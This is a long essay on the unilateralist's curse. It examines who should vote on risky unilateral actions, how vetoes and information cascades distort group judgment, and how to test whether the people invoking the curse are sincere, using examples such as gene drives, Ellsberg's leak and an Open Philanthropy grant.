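An imagined vote is a much weaker safeguard. Bostrom and colleagues think it should still help somewhat when people predict one another's views badly, provided that the optimists realise they are optimists. But that is hard to realise in the bell-curve model, where an agent who has a favourable estimate and knows nothing else about the others should predict that most of them agree with her, because her own evidence is her best guide to theirs. If all five agents reason this way, each one's imagined vote always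 matches her own view, and the bad initiative goes ahead 58% of the time, as before.

Applying the norm therefore requires some outside evidence of what the others think. Anyone who invokes the curse and says that everybody has already rejected the idea needs such evidence too.

### Who gets a vote

A gene drive passes an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring. Bostrom and colleagues mention gene drives as a source of unilateralist situations. Suppose three laboratories could each release mosquitoes with a gene drive that stops them from carrying malaria. The table shows how four invented electorates would vote on the release.

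| Who votes | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The three laboratories able to release the mosquitoes | 2 | 1 |
| Those three, plus two that gave up the work because they thought a release too dangerous | 2 | 3 |
| Twenty ecologists who study mosquitoes | 12 | 8 |
| The 50,000 people who live in the area | 15,000 | 35,000 |

The mosquitoes and the argument about the curse are the same in every row, but whoever draws up the list of voters can get either answer. The neutrality reply therefore fails in practice, even though the argument itself is neutral between the parties.

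Norms (2) and (3) give the vote to those able to act. Bostrom and colleagues defend this mainly by arguing that such a group is often easy to identify. But the group leaves out people who gave up the ability to act because they thought the initiative was a bad idea, as the two laboratories in the second row did. Bostrom and colleagues recognize that leaving them out can skew the result.

The 2016 article suggests two wider electorates. One consists of everyone competent enough to evaluate the initiative, which should make the verdict more accurate. But then somebody has to set the standard of competence, and an established group may set it at something very like its own qualifications. The other consists of everyone the initiative would affect, and here the reason is moral. In the paper's example, two of the three agents able to act are in favour, while nearly all of the millions who would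 live with the consequences think it would do more harm than good. Their votes might be poor evidence about mosquito ecology, yet it would be strange to ignore them. (An argument also exists for leaving out a party that won't be bound by the result.)

If the dispute is over releasing a secret, such as how to make HIV spread through the air, nobody can consult a large group without revealing it. In a note to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the researchers who know the method imagine that outsiders knew it too, and ask whether a majority of them would want it released in the actual world, where few people know it. That avoids the leak, but the researchers still have to guess the views of people they haven't asked.

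Bostrom and colleagues leave open who gets a vote, but someone who invokes the curse to say that a proposer is outvoted has to name the group of voters. He should do so before anyone counts, and give a reason for choosing that group that he would still accept if the count went against him.

### Ellsberg and the two versions of the paper

In the 2013 version's discussion of powerful groups, Bostrom and colleagues worry that the principle of conformity could widen existing differences in power. Besides the mafia cartel, they give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who in 1971 gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of how the United States became involved in the Vietnam War.

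The 2016 article drops that discussion and the cartel, and moves Ellsberg to the passage where Bostrom and colleagues ask whether history favours people who act alone. It adds the remark about biased procedures and the suggestion of an electorate chosen for competence. Someone who reads only the article will therefore find parts of the worry about power, but not the general statement of it.

In Ellsberg's case, the answer depends on whose votes count. The people able to leak the study were those with the security clearance to read it, and Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of them thought a leak would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have had to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues avoid this conclusion by counting outsiders, many of whom might have voted for the leak. The 2013 version of the paper mentions the American public and opponents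 of the war around the world.

Polls from the time give some idea of how the American public would have voted. Gallup (2021) reports a survey from late June 1971 in which 57% of adults said they had heard or read about the articles based on the study. Of those, 58% thought the newspapers had done the right thing in publishing them, and about 30% the wrong thing. But *The Polls* (1971) describes a Harris survey from the same summer in which 70% agreed that such documents should stay unpublished if there was any doubt about national security. In the same survey, 58% agreed that a democracy has to tell people the truth about how it got into the war. A wider electorate may therefore approve or reject publication depending on the question it is asked.

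Ellsberg couldn't have held this vote beforehand, either. The people in Gallup's sample had an opinion about publication because the newspapers had already published. They were also judging the newspapers, which isn't quite the same as judging Ellsberg for breaking the rules to give them the documents.

Deferring to existing institutions doesn't give a single answer either, because they can respond differently to the same disclosure. Classification rules barred Ellsberg from disclosing the study. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Pentagon Papers*, he first tried to persuade several anti-war senators to put it into the Congressional Record or hold hearings on it, and none did. After the leak, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the newspapers could continue publishing, because the government had not met the heavy burden of proving a threat to national security.

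It also matters whether the proposer tried an existing procedure before acting alone. Ellsberg went to people with the authority to disclose the study before he went to the press. That doesn't prove the leak was right, but it puts a proposer in a better position than never having asked.

Counting outsiders' votes would justify Ellsberg's leak. It would also justify breaking up the mafia cartel, since the bosses' neighbours would vote for that. But the bosses won't give their neighbours a vote, and a reckless leaker can imagine a grateful public as easily as Ellsberg could. If people can choose who gets a vote after making up their minds, the rule will restrain hardly anyone, whether they are acting alone or stopping someone else from acting.

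### One veto among five

Many appeals to the curse end by proposing that someone else should have to approve the project. If several people must each approve it, any one of them can block it, so the curse works in reverse and the most pessimistic of them decides.

Take a good project of value +1 and five reviewers whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each of them wrongly thinks it harmful with probability p = 0.159. If one objection is enough to stop it, the chance that the project fails is

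1 − (1 − p)^5 = 1 − 0.841^5 = 58%.

If three objections are needed, the chance is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 3%.

The table compares four rules for the same five people. The last column uses the earlier scale, on which a group that made no mistakes would score 0.40.

| Rule | Bad project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) never happens | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may go ahead | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
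| One person, picked beforehand, decides | 16% | 16% | 0.28 |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% | 0.35 |
| Any one may block | 0.01% | 58% | 0.21 |

A group that gives everyone a veto to escape the curse can end up as badly off as before. Any one member who mistakes a good action for a harmful one can now block it, and that kind of mistake is harder to notice than a harmful action.

Participants in the 2017 discussion of EA Funds reached the same point. One suggested that grants need not all be put under a central body, because veto power would be enough to defeat the curse. Another answered that a veto guards only against funding things that should not be funded, and does not help good projects that go unfunded. A third remarked that vetoes are "themselves subject to a unilateralist's curse, perhaps of a worse type".

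The remedy for the ordinary curse also works in reverse. A reviewer with a veto should imagine that everyone else is in favour and she alone would block the project, and she should treat their approval as evidence that she is too pessimistic. If she shares the veto with three others, she should use it only if she is at least 76% sure, on her own evidence, that the project would do harm, a threshold that comes from reversing the earlier calculation. When all four reviewers follow this rule, a good project of value +1 fails about 9% of the time instead of 50%.

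Someone who invokes the curse to ask that the proposer be 76% sure, but lets each of four reviewers object on a bare suspicion, is applying only half of the argument. One idea from the EA Funds discussion would make reviewers less quick to object, without any arithmetic. Managers with different worldviews would run each fund together, and each would have only three vetoes a year, so they would save them for grants they think are awful.

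### When a veto is the right rule

A veto can still be justified if bad projects are disastrous enough. In Sah and Stiglitz's two-reviewer case, the organisation should follow the reviewers when they agree, so whether each should have a veto depends on the projects on which they disagree. The organisation should require both approvals if those projects do more harm than good on average, and only one if they do more good than harm.

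For larger groups, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, work out how many approvals a committee should require. The answer depends on how often its members make each kind of mistake, and on a ratio they call β:

β = (share of projects that are bad × loss from a bad one) / (share that are good × gain from a good one).

If β is 1 and members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, a simple majority is best. With the five reviewers from the table, their conditions give these results:

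| Expected losses compared with expected gains (β) | Approvals to require out of five |
|---|---|
| 0.19 to 5.3 times | 3 |
| 5.3 to 149 times | 4 |
| 149 to about 4,200 times | 5 |
| More than about 4,200 times | Don't go ahead even if all five approve |

So if good and bad projects are equally common, a single veto makes sense only when a bad one does at least 149 times as much damage as a good one does good. Publishing a method for making a virus more contagious could easily meet that standard, but a critical essay about a charity's spending won't come close. The exact figures assume five equally skilled reviewers with independent errors, and less reliable reviewers would lower the threshold. If each were wrong 30% of the time instead of 16%, the threshold would be about 13 times. Someone who invokes the curse to argue for a veto doesn't need to defend any particular number, but does need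 to explain why the harm would be so much larger than the benefit.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that a group can get much of the protection of a veto without letting any one person block a project. Their 1985 paper considers several separate units, each of which can go ahead on its own, but only once its members agree. Suppose three funds each have two reviewers who must both approve a grant. With the same error rates as before, a bad project gets funded about 7% of the time, and a good one fails to get funded about 2.5% of the time. With one central fund and a single manager, both figures are 16%.

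A single committee of five that votes by majority makes slightly fewer mistakes overall than the three funds, and it needs one fewer reviewer. But if the committee has a bias that the model leaves out, founders it rejects can't apply to another fund, as they could if there were three. The curse is therefore an argument for a second opinion before each grant, but justifying a single fund takes further reasons, such as the cost of duplicated reviews.

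### Review boards and readers' votes

Davis uses the reversed curse to argue against censorship boards. If any one advance reader can stop a post that the rest of the board thinks is fine, the board itself creates the danger that its defenders describe when they cite the curse.

Davis suggests that readers' votes could do this instead. On many forums, a post becomes hard to find once enough readers vote it down. Suppose one member publishes somebody's home address, mistakenly thinking it would do good. Most members know better and vote the post down. Davis adds that if a majority approves of a post that proves harmful, the curse isn't the cause, because the community as a whole made the mistake.

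This works only if, as Davis specifies, the penalty is enough to prevent the harm. Commenters on the post doubted that it would be in the cases people worry about most. Readers can vote only on something they can already see, and by the time the vote has buried a home address, someone may have copied it. (One commenter noted that most bad posts do little damage and that people learn from the scores, so voting still reduces the problem a good deal.)

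Experts may also see a danger that ordinary readers miss. The vote will then go wrong unless the experts explain the danger, and an expert who explains why a post should disappear looks a lot like someone trying to silence its author. Readers can at least judge the explanation and vote on it too, unless sharing it would itself be dangerous.

The most useful reply in practice is that the members of a review board can vote among themselves. Davis's objection applies to a board on which one reader can block a post, not to advance review as such. Five reviewers who decide by majority can still stop the home address before anyone sees it, and by the earlier figures they wrongly stop a good post 3% of the time instead of 58%. For ordinary posts, even that may be more trouble than it's worth, and readers' votes will do.

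Some vetoes also block less than they seem to. When a permanent member vetoes a Security Council resolution, a group of countries can often still act outside the United Nations. An author whose post is rejected by a forum can usually publish it on her own website. But a funder that controls nearly all the money in a field has a full veto, as does an official whose signature the law requires. They therefore have more reason to ask whether the others share their doubts.

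### Whether the procedure could ever say yes

When someone invokes the curse, the proposer can ask him what procedure he would accept in place of her own judgment. In a good answer, he names who would decide, how many of them must agree, and when. For example, he might say, "Let's put it to the five laboratories next month, and a majority decides." The proposer may lose the vote, but she could have won it if the facts had been different.

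Other answers sound similar but would let almost nothing go ahead. Sempere's complaint was that ordinary members of the effective altruism movement had to "build consensus" before trying anything risky. If this means that everyone a proposer consults must agree, each of them has a veto. A good project of value +1 would get past five people 42% of the time, past ten 18%, and past twenty 3%. The more people she consults, the less likely she is to get permission, however good her idea is.

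Silence can act as a veto too. If someone has to wait for approval and nobody has to reply, an unanswered email stops the project just as a refusal would, and no one has to defend the decision. A deadline for replying helps, as long as everyone knows beforehand what happens when it passes.

A procedure's record shows more than its description does. A board that has considered forty proposals and approved none may have received forty bad ones, but anyone who recommends the board should be able to explain at least roughly what a successful proposal would look like. If they can't think of any evidence that would lead the board to approve one, they are asking for a ban and must justify it by the size of the harm.

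The eleventh foundation can ask these questions of the person who said that ten refusals should settle the matter. If his rule is that nobody should fund what another foundation has declined, each of the eleven has a veto, and a good project of value +1 would avoid a veto only about 15% of the time. He might instead suggest that the three funders who made separate assessments meet with the eleventh, go through the evidence and vote. The eleventh would probably lose that vote three to one unless somebody changed their mind, but it would still have good reason to accept, because it could try to persuade the others at the meeting.

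## Test whether dissenters' information has been heard

The eleventh foundation has agreed to a meeting because it might persuade the others, which it can do only if they take in what it knows. In the model, the other funders' refusals count against the project only as evidence that it would do harm. If that evidence is weak, or if the eleventh foundation knows a fact that would have changed their minds, the refusals should count for less.

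Pooling information, when a group can manage it, is also the best of the strategies that Bostrom and colleagues compare. Members share all their evidence and act on their best joint estimate. If five people do this in the bell-curve model, a bad project of value −1 goes ahead only about 1% of the time. The group scores 0.36 on the earlier scale, where perfection is 0.40, while a majority vote scores 0.35.

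That gain is small for so much discussion. But in the model, every member has an equally good estimate with independent errors, and voting works well under those conditions. It can fail badly when people know different things. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each sees two facts against the suspect and one in his favour, so all three vote guilty. If they had shared everything they knew, they would have seen three facts in his favour and two against.

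The three funders who assessed the project separately could be in the same position, sharing two worries while each knows a different point in the project's favour.

### What a row of refusals is worth

Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's impression of it is right 75% of the time. One unfavourable impression makes the odds 3 to 1 that the project is bad. Nine independent ones make them 3^9, or 19,683 to 1. The proposer's own favourable impression lowers the odds only to 6,561 to 1, so she should give up.

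Suppose instead that eight of the nine copied the first. The odds against the project are still only 3 to 1, and the proposer's favourable impression exactly cancels them. In both cases, someone invoking the curse can truthfully tell her that nine people turned the project down.

A commenter on Hornbein's post extends the point by imagining a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. His opinion then looks like the consensus, and acting against it looks unilateral. But if the other 10% follow many different gurus and all think he is wrong, their agreement may be better evidence than the majority's.

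Sensible people can end up copying one another even without a guru. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory of how this happens. Suppose funders decide one after another whether to back a new kind of project, and each can see the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. The first has an unfavourable impression and declines. The second also declines if its impression is unfavourable, but tosses a coin if its impression is favourable, because the two impressions cancel out. If the second declines, the third should decline even if its own impression is favourable, because the two earlier refusals outweigh it. The fourth learns nothing from the third's refusal, so it faces the same choice and declines too, as does everyone after it. This is an information cascade, in which people do best by making the same choice whatever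 their private evidence.

With impressions that are right 75% of the time, the first two funders both decline a bad project about 66% of the time and a good one about 16% of the time. That makes the odds against the project 4.2 to 1, and they stay there whether two funders have declined or two hundred. The survey's formula gives the chance that a long line of such funders settles on the right choice:

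p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

where p is the chance that one impression is right. At 75%, the line gets it right about 81% of the time and wrong about 19%. One funder judging alone would be wrong 25% of the time, so the crowd is barely an improvement. Nine funders who shared their impressions and followed the majority would be wrong about 5% of the time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because others ahead of them in the queue did.

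Cascades are also easy to break. After a proposer adds her own favourable impression, the odds against her project are only 1.4 to 1. One more independent favourable assessment shifts the odds to about 2 to 1 in favour. A proposer who faces a long row of refusals can therefore ask for an assessment from somebody who doesn't know about the earlier ones.

People in experiments copy less than this theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments and found that the average player went against her own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. Players who would have done better to follow the others usually didn't. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) disputed these estimates in a comment with the same title, and their later analysis of a larger dataset found the same tendency in a weaker form. So several refusals in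 a row probably contain more evidence than they would in a pure cascade, but less than the same number of independent refusals would.

In Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues' *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), 606 participants guessed over twenty rounds whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. Each participant saw one ball per round, which matched the majority colour 60% of the time. Groups of eight did better than groups of four when participants could see everyone's balls and guesses, but no better when they saw only their own balls and the others' guesses. This suggests that counting more refusals adds little unless the evidence behind them is also available.

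In the same experiment, some groups saw everyone's balls but not their guesses. They did worse than the groups that saw both, even though the guesses contained no new evidence. The difference was clear when the colours were nearly balanced. Participants then made the best guess 79% of the time if they could see others' guesses, and 73% if they couldn't. So when the evidence is close, a proposer who has read everything the others read should still take their conclusion seriously, because she may have misread the evidence.

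### Silence with nothing behind it

A refusal at least shows that somebody was asked. Often the person invoking the curse can show only that others haven't acted, and they may never have had the idea.

Suppose ten organisations could have run a campaign and none did. If all ten considered it and would have acted on a favourable impression, the odds against the campaign are 3^10, or 59,049 to 1. If each had only a 20% chance of ever considering it, an organisation stays inactive 95% of the time when the campaign is bad and 85% of the time when it is good. The odds are then

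(0.95 / 0.85)^10 ≈ 3 to 1,

about the same as for one considered refusal. Scher's reply that everybody else has thought of the idea and largely decided against it therefore needs support, because almost all of its force comes from the claim that they thought of it.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests that a proposer ask how confident she is that others haven't already had the idea and, if they have, why she hasn't seen anyone act on it. Somebody may have tried it quietly and failed. Scher adds that others may like the idea but think they are better suited to different work, in which case their inaction is no evidence against it.

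The same arithmetic applies when people are afraid to disagree. Suppose all ten organisations did consider the campaign, but only one in five of those that liked it would dare to say so. Ten public statements against it are then also worth about 3 to 1.

Someone who invokes the curse and also wants the proposer to stop arguing therefore weakens his own case. The riskier it is to disagree with him, the less anyone can learn from people's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues avoid this problem with their slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". The commenter on Hornbein's post reaches a similar rule, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", after complaining that people worried about the curse tend to suppress the independent thinking that makes a group's agreement worth having.

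Dissent can be useful even when the dissenter is overconfident. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which someone occasionally trusts her own evidence too much and acts on it instead of following the crowd. Her action reveals what she saw, which improves later decisions on average. When the act is dangerous, she can give the group the same benefit by telling them what she saw.

### Facts that only one person knows

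Letting a dissenter speak at a meeting may not be enough. In Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The other points in each profile were neutral.

In 18 groups, every member read the full profiles, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38, each member read about all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. Different members read different good points, so each group could still have assembled the full list by talking. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

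The researchers had told everyone that other members might have information they lacked, but discussion still failed to correct the groups' mistaken impression. In the version designed to make B look best, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. Only seven of the 38 groups chose A, and each of those included at least two members who had favoured A from the start, which is discouraging for a lone proposer with a decisive fact.

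These were students choosing between invented candidates, but later research supports the result. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a 2012 analysis of 65 such studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when every member had all the facts. One reason, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, is that people tend to mention and then repeat what everybody already knows.

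A friendly, talkative meeting doesn't show that dissenters' information has been heard. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Performance correlated at 0.50 with how much members discussed facts that only some of them knew, but at only 0.32 with how openly they talked in general. Groups also shared more when their members were alike and already knew the same things, so the groups with the most to gain from sharing shared the least.

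The order of discussion matters. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which people solved 61% of such problems when they didn't know the others' preferences, and 28% when they did. Among face-to-face groups, 40% of those that exchanged facts before preferences succeeded, compared with 7% of those that began with preferences.

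Someone who invokes the curse usually starts by telling the proposer that everyone else is against her, so she hears the others' preferences first. The eleventh foundation can't make the other funders forget how they decided, but it can ask each of them to send a written list of what they know for and against before the meeting. It can also ask the most respected funder to speak last. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted in reverse order of seniority, which Bikhchandani and colleagues present as a way to stop senior judges from swaying the rest.

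### Holding a real hearing

Suppose a researcher at a housing charity wants to publish a list of landlords whose properties have dangerous heaters. Her director invokes the unilateralist's curse and says that every other housing group has rejected the idea. She can ask him a few questions to find out how strong a reason this is not to publish.

She first asks who considered it. He names six groups, but two of them never discussed a list. She asks what the other four knew, and learns that they all feared landlords would evict tenants who complained. Then she asks which of them reached that view separately. Two did, and the other two followed their lead. So far, the six refusals have been reduced to two independent ones, both based on the same fear.

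Next she tells him about a law they don't know of, passed last year, that bans such evictions. He doubts that the courts enforce it. She asks what would change his mind, and he says he would support the list if tenants had won most of the cases brought under the law. She can now count the cases, and the result will improve the decision either way.

The director is entitled to ask her the same questions. She may have learned about the law from a single newspaper article, and she may have decided to publish before looking for evidence against doing so. In the essay on digital minds, an organisation that wants to make its cause a political issue first asks its peers, learns why they all expect this to do harm, and drops the plan.

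A hearing doesn't have to end in agreement. Bostrom and colleagues mention Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions can't disagree. They doubt that it applies to most practical disputes, because real people start from different assumptions. People also cling to their first preference. Nicholson and colleagues report one estimate that almost half of groups would miss the best option for this reason even if their members exchanged every fact. So if the director checks the court cases and still refuses, the researcher can think him stubborn, but she can't say that he ignored her evidence, and the remaining question is who decides.

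A staged consultation can look much like a real one from outside. One sign of staging is that the director has already announced the decision, which leaves him little reason to listen. Another is that nobody can say what the dissenter's main point was. A simple test is to ask the director to state the researcher's point in words she accepts, and then explain why it doesn't settle the matter. A director who replies only that she "had her chance to comment" probably can't do this.

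Appointing somebody to argue the other side is a poor substitute for hearing from actual dissenters. Nicholson and colleagues describe one experiment in which each member had to argue for a different candidate. More unshared facts came out, but the decisions were no better. In another experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal friction. An appointed critic can find flaws in an argument, but wouldn't know about the new eviction law unless the researcher had told him.

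### Reasons too dangerous to share

Sometimes the people holding back can't explain why, because the explanation would cause the harm they fear. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others kept quiet for the same reason. People in that position can't discuss the idea with each other, and an outsider who has the same idea will find no public discussion of it.

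Scher says a proposer should probably trust dissenters who won't explain their objection, and there is a good case for that. A group with a truly dangerous secret would refuse to explain, and a proposer who insists on an explanation before stopping may force the group to choose between two disasters, revealing the secret or letting her go ahead.

But anybody can claim to have a secret reason, and nobody can check it. The more often people make this claim without cause, the weaker it is as evidence. Suppose that 5% of proposals like hers carry a real hidden danger, and that people who know of one always say so. If people also object on secret grounds to 5% of harmless proposals, the claim raises the chance of a real danger from 5% to about 51%. If they object to half of the harmless ones, it rises to only about 10%. When a community always defers to such claims, people are tempted to misuse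 them, and over time the honest ones become less believable. Scher gives no evidence of how often the claims are true, so a proposer has to judge from the record of the people making them.

A confidential outside reviewer could check the claim, so that nobody has to simply trust or ignore it. The journals that agreed to seek outside advice on risky papers did something similar. Both sides would choose a reviewer with the expertise to understand the danger and no stake in the result. The reviewer would see the secret reason and the proposer's evidence, then report only whether the danger is real and whether her evidence answers it. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, a claim with a 10% chance of being true rises to 50% when the reviewer confirms it and falls to about 1% when the reviewer doesn't.

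The reviewer has to see the proposer's evidence too, or the review will repeat the original problem with one more person on the invoker's side. A reviewer from the same small circle may also share its blind spots. Telling even a few people can have large effects. When war broke out, Rotblat changed his mind and confided in colleagues, which Bostrom and his coauthors say set off Britain's atomic bomb project.

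If the secret is too dangerous to share even with a reviewer, the people holding it can usually still reveal something about it, such as the general kind of harm, how many people assessed it separately, and the date when they will reassess it. In their joint statement on cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had found weaknesses but withheld their methods.

Someone who refuses to do any of this may still be telling the truth. The proposer then has to weigh a small chance of a real danger against what she would lose by waiting. If she wants to publish a virus's genome, even a 10% chance that the warning is honest is a strong reason to hold off. But if she wants to publicly criticize a charity's accounts, it is hard to imagine a secret that would justify her silence, and she can reasonably go ahead unless the charity lets an outsider look at its reasons.

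## Test whether the person invoking the curse shares the costs

When an invoker keeps his reasons secret, a proposer can still look at what he gives up. If a laboratory director asks a rival to keep a virus's genome private while he prepares to publish a similar one, she can fairly doubt that the danger is what worries him. People often put this by asking whether he has any skin in the game, but they may mean three different things:

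- Loss: he would lose something himself if she didn't go ahead.
- Same limit: he accepts, for his own similar acts, the limit he wants her to accept.
- No gain: he wouldn't benefit from her holding back.

The table applies these tests to four people who might ask a laboratory not to publish a genome.

| Who asks | Loses something? | Accepts the same limit? | Gains nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival who will publish a similar genome next month | No | No | No |
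| A rival who has locked away three similar genomes | No | Yes | No |
| A vaccine developer who needs the genome | Yes | Has nothing to publish | Yes |
| A retired virologist | No | Has nothing to publish | Yes |

The vaccine developer's sincerity is the hardest to doubt, because she is arguing against her own interest. Few invokers are in that position, and a proposer can't put them there, but she can ask them to accept the limit they want to place on her. The request follows from the argument itself, since if the curse is a reason for one laboratory to hold back, it is a reason for every laboratory in the same situation. The rival who has locked away three genomes still benefits from the proposer's silence, but he is following the rule he recommends.

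She should check how he words the limit. If he works on influenza, a ban on publishing "coronavirus genomes" restricts only her, while a ban on publishing "genomes of viruses that spread through the air" may restrict them both. The wording should describe whatever makes the act dangerous, and it should cover something he does or plans to do.

### The nation that wants a vote but won't accept the result

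Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which one party openly refuses the limit. Each of five nations could carry out a geoengineering project that would affect the whole world. Four agree to hold a majority vote among the five and abide by the result. The fifth also wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome.

Bostrom and colleagues offer two possible reasons, for further discussion, to leave the fifth nation out of the vote. Accepting a vote is arguably a sacrifice, because each nation gives up some of its authority to decide for itself, and it seems unfair for the fifth to influence the others' decision without making the same sacrifice. Leaving it out might also encourage nations to accept such votes.

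In the bell-curve model, if the fifth nation ignores the vote, a bad project of value −1 goes ahead about 17% of the time instead of 3%, which is slightly worse than letting a single nation decide for everyone.

Taking away the fifth nation's vote doesn't change that 17%. If the fifth nation favours the project, it will go ahead with it whatever the count. If it opposes the project, the vote passes only if at least three of the other four are in favour, whether or not the fifth takes part. So excluding it is useful only as a penalty, and the penalty works only if the fifth nation wants a say in the others' decisions.

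Someone who invokes the curse is in the fifth nation's position if he asks a proposer to accept the group's verdict but would ignore a verdict against his own project. The others have good grounds to deny him a vote until he agrees to abide by the result. They should still listen to him, because he may know something about the proposed project that they don't.

### Sempere's charge and the replies to it

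According to Sempere, members of effective altruism have to build consensus, but its leaders don't face the same limit, since Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI on its own judgment. The essay also lists other bets, including policy advocacy that Sempere says contributed to excessive inflation in the United States in 2021, and describes a leadership that wants to "be in control" and is slow to trust people.

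Eric Neyman answered in a comment on Sempere's March 2024 forum post. He imagines a button that would make all mosquitoes disappear. The curse applies if a thousand thoughtful people each have one, but not if only one person does. Neyman thinks Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire whose money Open Philanthropy gives away, was nearly alone in having both the money for the OpenAI grant and the idea of making it. But many people could start an AI campaign with inflammatory tactics, so someone considering one should ask why nobody has.

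A good reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that the same rule can require very different levels of confidence from a funder and an ordinary member. By the earlier figures, an agent needs to be only 50% sure if no one else can act, but 96% sure if they are one of a hundred who can. If one other donor could have made the grant, the funder would still have needed to be only 65% sure.

Awkwardly, though, this reply implies that the curse gives a funder less reason for restraint as it comes to dominate a field, so the argument applies least to the party with the most power. A lone funder still has a reason to consult others, since a group that votes makes fewer mistakes than one person deciding alone.

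Another commenter, JWS, rejected the charge for a different reason. JWS had read it as a claim that the funder's staff deliberately used warnings about risk to keep members in line, and thought that claim was wrong. A third, Arepo, replied that Sempere's point was that the funder itself didn't seem to respect the concerns it professed. JWS then distinguished an intentional strategy from an unintended effect, and agreed that some leaders respond poorly to feedback. A double standard can exclude people without anyone planning it, so Sempere doesn't need to prove a strategy. But he does need to show that those who warned members about the curse made the grant, or at least answered to the people who did, because a member can't hold Open Philanthropy's grants against a stranger who gives the warning on a forum.

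A defender of the funder could also say that it consulted more widely than an ordinary member would. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) says it proposed a partnership after OpenAI asked about funding for safety research. It would give $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI, talked to its leaders, and discussed the idea with technical advisors and several other organisations, including AI laboratories and groups focused on safety.

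Few members could consult so many well-informed people. But the page doesn't report what those organisations advised or whether any of them objected. It discloses that two of the technical advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. The funder deserves credit for disclosing this, because readers can then give less weight to that part of the advice. Still, advisors so close to both sides can't provide much of the independent judgment that makes consulting worthwhile.

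The defence also implies that if the funder was entitled to ask around and then decide for itself, so is a member in a comparable position. Telling her to build consensus holds her to a stricter standard.

The grant's results don't settle whether the funder judged well. Moskovitz has since written that it is hard to establish what difference a board member makes, though he credits Karnofsky with making room for concerns about safety and governance.

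### Why accepting a cost is evidence

Anyone can claim to care only about the common good, so the claim alone is weak evidence. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper about relations between states, explains that a person can't credibly reveal her intentions if others know she has a reason to bluff. The best-known solution is a costly signal, an action that an insincere person is unlikely to take because of what she would lose.

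The size of the cost matters less than who finds it expensive. Számadó, Samu and Takács tested this with 196 students in Budapest (*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, 2022). Some played senders of high or low quality, and others decided from a sender's signal whether to give that sender a prize worth 1,200 forints. In the version where theory predicted honesty, the stronger signal cost high-quality senders 200 forints more than the weaker one and low-quality senders 1,500 more, so bluffing lost money even when it won the prize.

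That difference between the senders increased honesty much more than the cost to honest senders did. Signals were very reliable even when the experimenters paid high-quality senders for using the stronger signal. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result mathematically for a broad class of models.

So someone who invokes the curse on principle doesn't have to suffer for it. If he really thinks that publishing such genomes does more harm than good, he gives up little by promising not to publish them, since he didn't want to anyway. A gatekeeper who makes the same promise gives up the freedom he was trying to keep for himself.

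Suppose 100 people invoke the curse in similar disputes, and 30 of them are gatekeepers who mainly want to control who may act. (People can also gatekeep without meaning to, but no signal can reveal an intention they don't have.) The proposers ask all 100 to accept the same limit. Of the 30 gatekeepers, 70% refuse, which makes 21. Of the 70 principled invokers, 20% refuse, which makes 14. They might refuse because the limit as drafted would also stop harmless work. The chance that someone who refuses is a gatekeeper is therefore

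0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 21 / 35 = 60%.

A refusal raises the chance that the invoker is gatekeeping from 30% to 60%, while an acceptance lowers it to about 14%. All these numbers are invented. Before using the test, a proposer should think about how many sincere people would refuse the particular limit she has in mind, because a badly drafted limit will make honest people look like gatekeepers. If 50% of the principled invokers refused, a refusal would raise the chance only to about 38%.

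Even a clear result may not change what she should do. Suppose an invoker says he has a secret reason. If he is principled, there is a 50% chance the danger is real. If he is a gatekeeper, his claim is no evidence and the chance is 5%. The overall chance is about 37% before she tests him, and it falls to 23% if he refuses the limit. That might be low enough to publish a critical essay, but it is far too high to publish the genome of a dangerous virus.

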